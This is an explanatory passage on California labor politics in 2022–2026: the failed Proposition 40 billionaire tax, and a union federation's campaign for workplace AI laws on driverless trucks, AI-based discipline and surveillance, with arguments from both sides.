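Two of the state's largest unions did not support the tax. The California Teachers Association, with more than 300,000 members, opposed it, and SEIU California, the state council to which Regan's own union belongs, stayed neutral. According to Meyerson (2026), a columnist who favored the tax, both objected mainly to where the money would go. Since 1988 the state has had to reserve about 40 percent of its general fund for schools, and Proposition 40 would have kept its revenue outside that guarantee. The teachers feared that this would set a precedent, and that the campaign against the tax would defeat a separate measure extending the top income-tax bracket, which helps fund schools. Other SEIU locals saw little benefit for their own members, including thousands of home-care workers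 whose jobs were also at risk.

Regan's reputation made matters worse. His union had a history of filing ballot measures and offering to withdraw them in return for concessions from employers. The Los Angeles Times reported allegations that he had asked Newsom to help the union unionize two hospitals in exchange for dropping the tax. Regan denied this, and Gonzalez defended his motives, saying he was warning about the cuts.

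Firefighters' leaders also opposed the measure. Gonzalez acknowledged that the federation included both teachers and firefighters, but suggested that their leaders in Sacramento did not share the views of ordinary members. She cited the heads of the Los Angeles and San Francisco teachers' unions, who had spoken for the tax at the convention. Those locals belong both to the California Teachers Association and to a rival national union, through which they belong to the federation. The support of two local leaders is weak evidence of what ordinary teachers thought. A poll that found 63 percent of teachers in favor is better evidence, although Regan's union paid for it.

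In June, Newsom called for a national tax on billionaires while fighting the state one, as Cooper (2026) reported. Critics of the state tax argued that it would drive the very rich out of California, which gets nearly half of its personal income tax from the top 1 percent of earners. Gonzalez answered that leaving would not spare them the tax, because it applied to anyone who had lived in the state on January 1. Her answer did not address the income tax that California would lose in later years if billionaires left. The California Budget & Policy Center also expected a court challenge to the residency date. Gonzalez accepted that a national tax was a rational idea, but asked where Newsom had been when Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren were proposing one.

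Becerra also opposed the tax, but the federation still endorsed him. Its delegates were evidently unwilling to make Proposition 40 a condition of support in the governor's race, which limited the pressure Gonzalez could put on other Democrats.

By late August, opponents had bought almost $90 million of television advertising. Google co-founder Sergey Brin was a major funder, and his group had proposed competing measures to undercut the tax. Gonzalez assumed the billionaires would outspend labor. She planned for union members to talk to their friends and coworkers, and to ask who had paid for each advertisement.

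Voters rejected Proposition 40 in November. Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026). That was about the same advantage the app companies had over labor on Proposition 22 in 2020. The measure also had only 54 percent support in an independent poll in May, which left little room for the losses ballot measures often suffer during a campaign. Labor's divisions mattered too, because the teachers' association and SEIU are usually the largest funders of Democratic campaigns in the state, and neither was on Gonzalez's side.

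The teachers' fear of losing school funding appears not to have come true. Hwang, Yu and Kuang (2026) reported in *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* that voters approved a tax on high incomes at the same election. Regan's union plans to try again with a billionaire tax in 2028, when the federation is next due to hold a convention.

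## How did workplace technology become a priority of the federation?

On September 30, 2026, about five weeks before voters rejected the billionaire tax, Newsom signed four bills on workplace AI that the federation had sponsored. This was the federation's biggest victory on technology. It followed more than four years of withdrawn, stalled and vetoed bills, the first of which predated Gonzalez's leadership.

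### AB 1651

Ash Kalra, a Democratic assemblymember from San Jose, introduced AB 1651 on January 13, 2022, eight days after Gonzalez left the Assembly. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that the bill originally concerned a yearly state report on workplace injuries. On April 18 Kalra turned it into the Workplace Technology Accountability Act, which would have regulated most of the ways employers collect data on workers and use software to manage them.

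*Almost no laws protect workers from secret employer surveillance* (Lodewick, 2022) lists the federation as one of the sponsors of a bill to set broad rules for workplace technology. Gonzalez worked at the federation by then, but she did not yet lead it and could not lobby legislators. Mitch Steiger, a federation lobbyist, did much of the public advocacy. Supporting evidence came from a 2021 UC Berkeley Labor Center report, which found growing surveillance of workers in retail, hospitality, construction and health care, CalMatters reported. So the federation was already pursuing broad technology rules when Gonzalez arrived, although her warehouse quota law, AB 701, had set a precedent the year before.

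AB 1651 went much further than that law. It covered job applicants and independent contractors as well as employees, in both government and business. Employers would have had to tell workers what data they collected and why, let them correct it, and assess the likely harm of a new system before using it. They could not have relied solely on electronic monitoring to decide whom to hire, promote, discipline or fire. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1651* (2022) defined an algorithm as any computational process that "makes or assists an employment-related decision", which, read literally, includes a spreadsheet that ranks salespeople.

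The California Chamber of Commerce labeled the bill a "job killer" and set out its objections in CalChamber (2022). Under the bill, employers could keep data only if it was "strictly necessary" for one of seven purposes, and they risked a $20,000 fine for each violation. The Chamber argued that a company might therefore have to read a worker's personal emails to decide which to delete, and might delete evidence of harassment or unpaid wages. It also warned that a company might need "independent corroboration", a term the bill did not define, before it could discipline someone caught on a security camera committing a crime.

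These were mostly drafting problems, and amendments could have fixed many of them, but the sponsors left themselves almost no time to make any. The Assembly's labor committee passed the bill 5-2 on April 20, and Kalra withdrew it on April 26, the day before its next hearing. He said the issue was complex and needed more discussion (Office of Assemblymember Ash Kalra, 2022). In *Assembly Bill 1651 (Kalra) Pulled from Committee Hearing Following Quick Advocacy Efforts*, Withrow (2022) told members of an association of local government districts that the association's fast lobbying was responsible. Both explanations are plausible, since the bill would have covered nearly every workplace in the state and lasted only eight days.

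### Driverless trucks

The next major bill, AB 316, was narrower and easier to explain. It would have required a human operator in any autonomous vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, launched it with the federation in January 2023, six months after Gonzalez took over. Its authors were two Democrats, Kalra and Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, and a Republican, Tom Lackey, who had spent almost 30 years in the highway patrol.

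Gonzalez told the rally that people wrongly thought organized labor disliked technology. "Well, we like tech as long as it does good," she said. She said technology could make work more efficient and safer, but a heavy truck with no person aboard as a safety net did not.

The Senate passed the bill 36-2, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*, and Newsom vetoed it on September 22, 2023. He called the bill unnecessary because existing law already let the Department of Motor Vehicles regulate autonomous trucks. The state still required safety drivers in them at the time, according to FreightWaves' *Governor vetoes autonomous trucking ban in California*. Newsom also told the state's labor agency to study how to soften the effect on jobs. Gonzalez called the veto shocking and estimated that removing drivers would eliminate 250,000 jobs in the state, Fortune (2023) reported.

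Newsom was right that the department had the authority, but the unions were worried partly for that reason. They expected it to allow driverless trucks without the Legislature's consent, and they wanted elected representatives to decide. The Senate had passed the bill 36-2, but the Legislature did not override the veto. Newsom vetoed a nearly identical bill in September 2024, and another attempt failed in 2025.

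### A campaign beyond California

On January 14, 2025, 256 people from 136 organizations met in Sacramento for a conference called Making Tech Work for Workers. University of California labor centers, unions and worker advocates convened it, according to The Markup's *Fearing AI Will Take Their Jobs, Workers Plan a Long Battle*. The federation took part.

Participants described home-care workers threatened with GPS tracking, and a port where automated equipment had cut the number of mechanics from 300 to 20. The conference's report, *Making Tech Work for Workers*, lists the policies they wanted, including three that the federation pursued: human operators in large trucks, disclosure of the technology employers use, and a rule that managers must make their own assessment when an algorithm suggests firing someone.

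Gonzalez saw much of the new technology as surveillance, or "the old boss with new tools". She said she was working with labor leaders in Oregon, Massachusetts, Washington and Wisconsin on laws to protect workers' privacy. Two California agencies were drafting rules on automated decisions, but she was reluctant to rely on regulations because they take years to finish and enforce. She cited the rules protecting workers from heat on the job, which had taken most of a decade.

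Her work with other states became more formal that July, when the AFL-CIO launched a task force on AI to help its state federations. Gonzalez leads it with Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts federation. The US Senate had just removed from a bill a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and Gonzalez said this made it urgent to prepare other states to act. The task force planned to write model legislation based on bills from California, Massachusetts and elsewhere, and to help unions negotiate over AI in their contracts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces*. By August 2026, union leaders in Iowa were asking Gonzalez how to pass some of her bills.

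### The No Robo Bosses Act

The federation's main bill in 2025 was SB 7, the first No Robo Bosses Act, by Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Stockton. It would have stopped employers from relying primarily on AI to discipline or fire workers. Employers would have had to notify workers before using AI this way and have a person review the decisions. As of August 2025, the bill also banned tools that predict workers' behavior, emotions or personality.

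Newsom vetoed the bill that fall. He said it was too broad and would affect even innocuous uses of AI, according to Walters in *Union leaders warn Newsom their campaign support hinges on his AI stance*.

Gonzalez responded by making AI an issue in Newsom's expected campaign for president. On February 4, 2026, she held a press conference near the Capitol with Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, and the heads of four state federations. Charlie Wishman, president of the Iowa federation, said Newsom should expect questions there about his record on AI. Gonzalez doubted that union members would be very motivated "to walk precincts for somebody" who ignored what was taking away their jobs. She announced that her federation would sponsor or support about two dozen AI bills that year.

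The governor's spokeswoman, Tara Gallegos, replied that no governor had done more to regulate AI in a way that protected workers "without killing jobs or innovation". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Newsom also faced an expected $18 billion state deficit and that the state depended increasingly on AI for tax revenue. The unions' threat was limited because the AFL-CIO's national leaders decide on its presidential endorsement. But Shuler was one of those leaders, and her presence made the warning harder to dismiss.

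McNerney's new bill, SB 947, dropped the advance notice in a concession to Newsom. On its way through the Legislature, it also lost an appeals process for workers, their right to sue to make an employer comply, and its coverage of contractors. The final bill banned employers from using AI to discipline or fire workers without human oversight and corroborating data. After Newsom signed it, Gonzalez said, "It should be a stronger bill," according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026).

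Gonzalez has said that she first saw algorithms managing people at app companies as well as in Amazon's warehouses. Proposition 22 made app drivers contractors, whom SB 947 no longer covers, so the law does not protect some of the workers whom software manages most closely. Removing the right to sue also left SB 947 weaker in that respect than AB 701, which lets warehouse workers ask a court to order compliance.

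### The 2026 bills

SB 947 was one of five labor bills on AI that Newsom signed on September 30. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) listed them with their sponsors.

| Bill | What it does | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Requires human oversight and corroborating data when employers use AI to discipline or fire workers | The federation and the Teamsters |
| SB 951 | Gives workers more information about layoffs caused by AI and orders a state study of AI's effect on hiring and the workforce | The federation |
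| AB 1331 | Bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms | The federation and the Teamsters |
| AB 1883 | Bans AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their brains and nerves | The federation and the Teamsters |
| AB 1979 | Keeps licensed professionals, not AI, in charge of clinical decisions | California Nurses Association |

Nine AI bills sponsored by the federation, the Teamsters, the nurses or the Communications Workers of America reached Newsom that year. Seven became law, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). Newsom vetoed two health care bills. One would have stopped employers from replacing mental health workers with AI, and the other would have protected health care workers who refuse to follow an AI recommendation. Other unions also won bills, including one requiring public school employees to be human.

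Annette Bernhardt, who directs the technology and work program at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, called the laws "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" but said much more remained to be done. Merchant (2026) added in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* that the country had few other such protections, so it was not hard for these to be the strongest.

It is hard to tell how much the February threat contributed. Newsom had a political reason to please unions before a presidential campaign, but he could also sign SB 947 without reversing himself because it was narrower than the bill he had vetoed.

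AB 1898, by Assemblymember Nick Schultz, would have required employers to give workers 90 days' written notice before introducing AI tools that monitor them or make decisions about them. Gonzalez had thought it was the bill most likely to pass, but it died in her old committee, Assembly Appropriations. She told KQED that the industry had probably had it killed because the idea was so obvious. She may be right, but the committee typically gives no reasons for its decisions.

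Advance notice was one of the main requirements proposed in AB 1651 in 2022. It was part of SB 7, was dropped from SB 947 and failed again in AB 1898. The unions had won limits on particular uses of AI, but not a general right for workers to know in advance which tools their employer would use.

### Her case and the replies

In the KQED interview in August 2026, Gonzalez said AI might cause catastrophic job losses, but "that's a political decision", not something people had to accept. She rejected the comparison with the industrial revolution and preferred one with NAFTA, the 1990s trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. In her account, American elites chose to send jobs to cheaper workers abroad, which made rich people richer and hollowed out parts of the country, and companies now want to send skilled work to computers for the same reason.

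Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology industry group, gave the main counterargument in 2025. He said progress often comes from technology that replaces workers, such as elevator operators and gas station attendants. He argued that limiting AI would therefore slow wage and economic growth, and that unions should instead push for better programs for people who lose their jobs.

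Atkinson's examples show that an economy can absorb the loss of particular occupations, but not what would happen if many skilled occupations shrank at once. Programs for displaced workers are also a political decision, which is close to Gonzalez's point. Her comparison with NAFTA is flawed too, because NAFTA was one agreement that Congress could have rejected, whereas thousands of companies adopt AI separately, often in competition with firms in other states and countries. A state can set conditions on how companies adopt AI, but it has much less control over the total number of jobs.

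The evidence on AI's effect on jobs is still inconclusive. In June 2026, economists said AI had not yet caused significant job losses but that large changes could come soon, according to NOTUS's *Labor Unions Can’t Keep Up With AI*. That month, Ben Hyman of the California Policy Lab wanted policymakers to keep watching the patterns he saw in the Bay Area, in some tech-heavy sectors and among college graduates highly exposed to AI, the California Governor's Office (2026) reported.

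Gonzalez also said that computers would do the work less well than people, which is the weakest part of her case. As Walters noted, technology companies are already cutting staff as AI takes over coding. AI also threatens more workers if it does their jobs well. Her claim that people won't want robot nurses or teachers is stronger, because it depends partly on what patients and parents value.

#### Human oversight

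Gonzalez's model for human oversight of technology is the airline cockpit. Computers have flown planes for a long time, but airlines still keep two pilots aboard who are skilled enough to take over when the computer fails. She would accept a truck that a computer drives more safely than a person would, as long as a person was there too.

Truckers News' *CA governor vetos bill requiring drivers in autonomous trucks* reported that the autonomous vehicle industry said AB 316 would amount to a permanent ban. "Ban" is an exaggeration, because the trucks could still operate with someone aboard. But a company that must pay an operator for every truck saves little on labor, so it has much less reason to buy autonomous trucks. The comparison with pilots also doesn't help a regulator decide what to do if driverless trucks prove safer without an operator. In that case, Gonzalez's position rests on protecting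 jobs, which is a legitimate aim but a different argument.

She applies the same principle to discipline, citing the health care company Kaiser, which tried using AI to monitor the tone of nurses' calls with patients. She said nurses could face discipline based on the software's analysis, even though a good call might begin with a patient sobbing and end with both people joking.

Employers have a good objection to requiring a second source for some kinds of evidence, such as video. When the federation sponsored AB 1221, a 2025 bill on workplace surveillance, a business coalition repeated the Chamber's example of the security camera and added that the employer would need more evidence even if a manager had watched the recording. The case for a second source is much stronger when the evidence is a score for tone, because the score is a guess about what someone's behavior means, while a recording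 shows what they did.

#### Surveillance

Gonzalez argues that privacy law has not kept up with workplace monitoring tools. California bans audio and video recording in workplace bathrooms, she said, but employers could still use heat sensors to follow workers there and measure how long they stayed. She also described earbuds that read brain activity to detect whether a worker is discontented, which could help a company spot people likely to join a union. In support of AB 1221, the federation cited the survey company Perceptyx, which had said it could produce a "union vulnerability index" showing which groups of workers were most likely to unionize.

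The business coalition answered that telling workers where every surveillance tool is could defeat the purpose of tools meant to prevent theft, and that a ban on facial recognition would be impractical because many employees clock in on phones that use it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Workplace surveillance tools* (2025) suggested that the bill's author consider narrow exceptions to the disclosure rule, and he agreed to allow facial recognition for unlocking devices and secure areas. In 2022, the Chamber had argued more broadly that tracking a delivery driver helps customers plan and helps the company find a driver who needs roadside assistance.

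These are good reasons to allow some monitoring, but they do little to justify sensors in bathrooms or earbuds that read brain activity. The bills that became law in 2026 targeted those extreme practices, which made the bills easier to defend, but they did not restrict most everyday monitoring.

#### Benefits to workers

Marisa Lagos of KQED asked whether there could also be benefits for workers from AI. "I'm sure there could be," Gonzalez said, but she was not convinced she had seen any. She later said that fewer and fewer people believed AI was good for much beyond making memes and posters or doing advanced web searches.

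That is a harder line than in 2023, when she said unions liked technology that did good. The two statements are consistent, because she had supported technology on that condition and later doubted that AI had met it. In the 2026 interview, she still agreed that software could help a driver stay in the lane, but only after the interviewer asked about benefits, which she had brought up herself in 2023.

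Some of the best replies come from inside the labor movement. At the 2025 conference, care workers wanted technology that would record their hours accurately, and teachers were excited about AI translation. The American Federation of Teachers, the CFT's national union, went further in July 2025 by joining Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in launching a $23 million academy to train its members to use AI. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, said it was "not anti-technology" but wanted a better balance, with more attention to the harms. Weingarten's position is closer to Gonzalez's statements in 2023 than to those in 2026.
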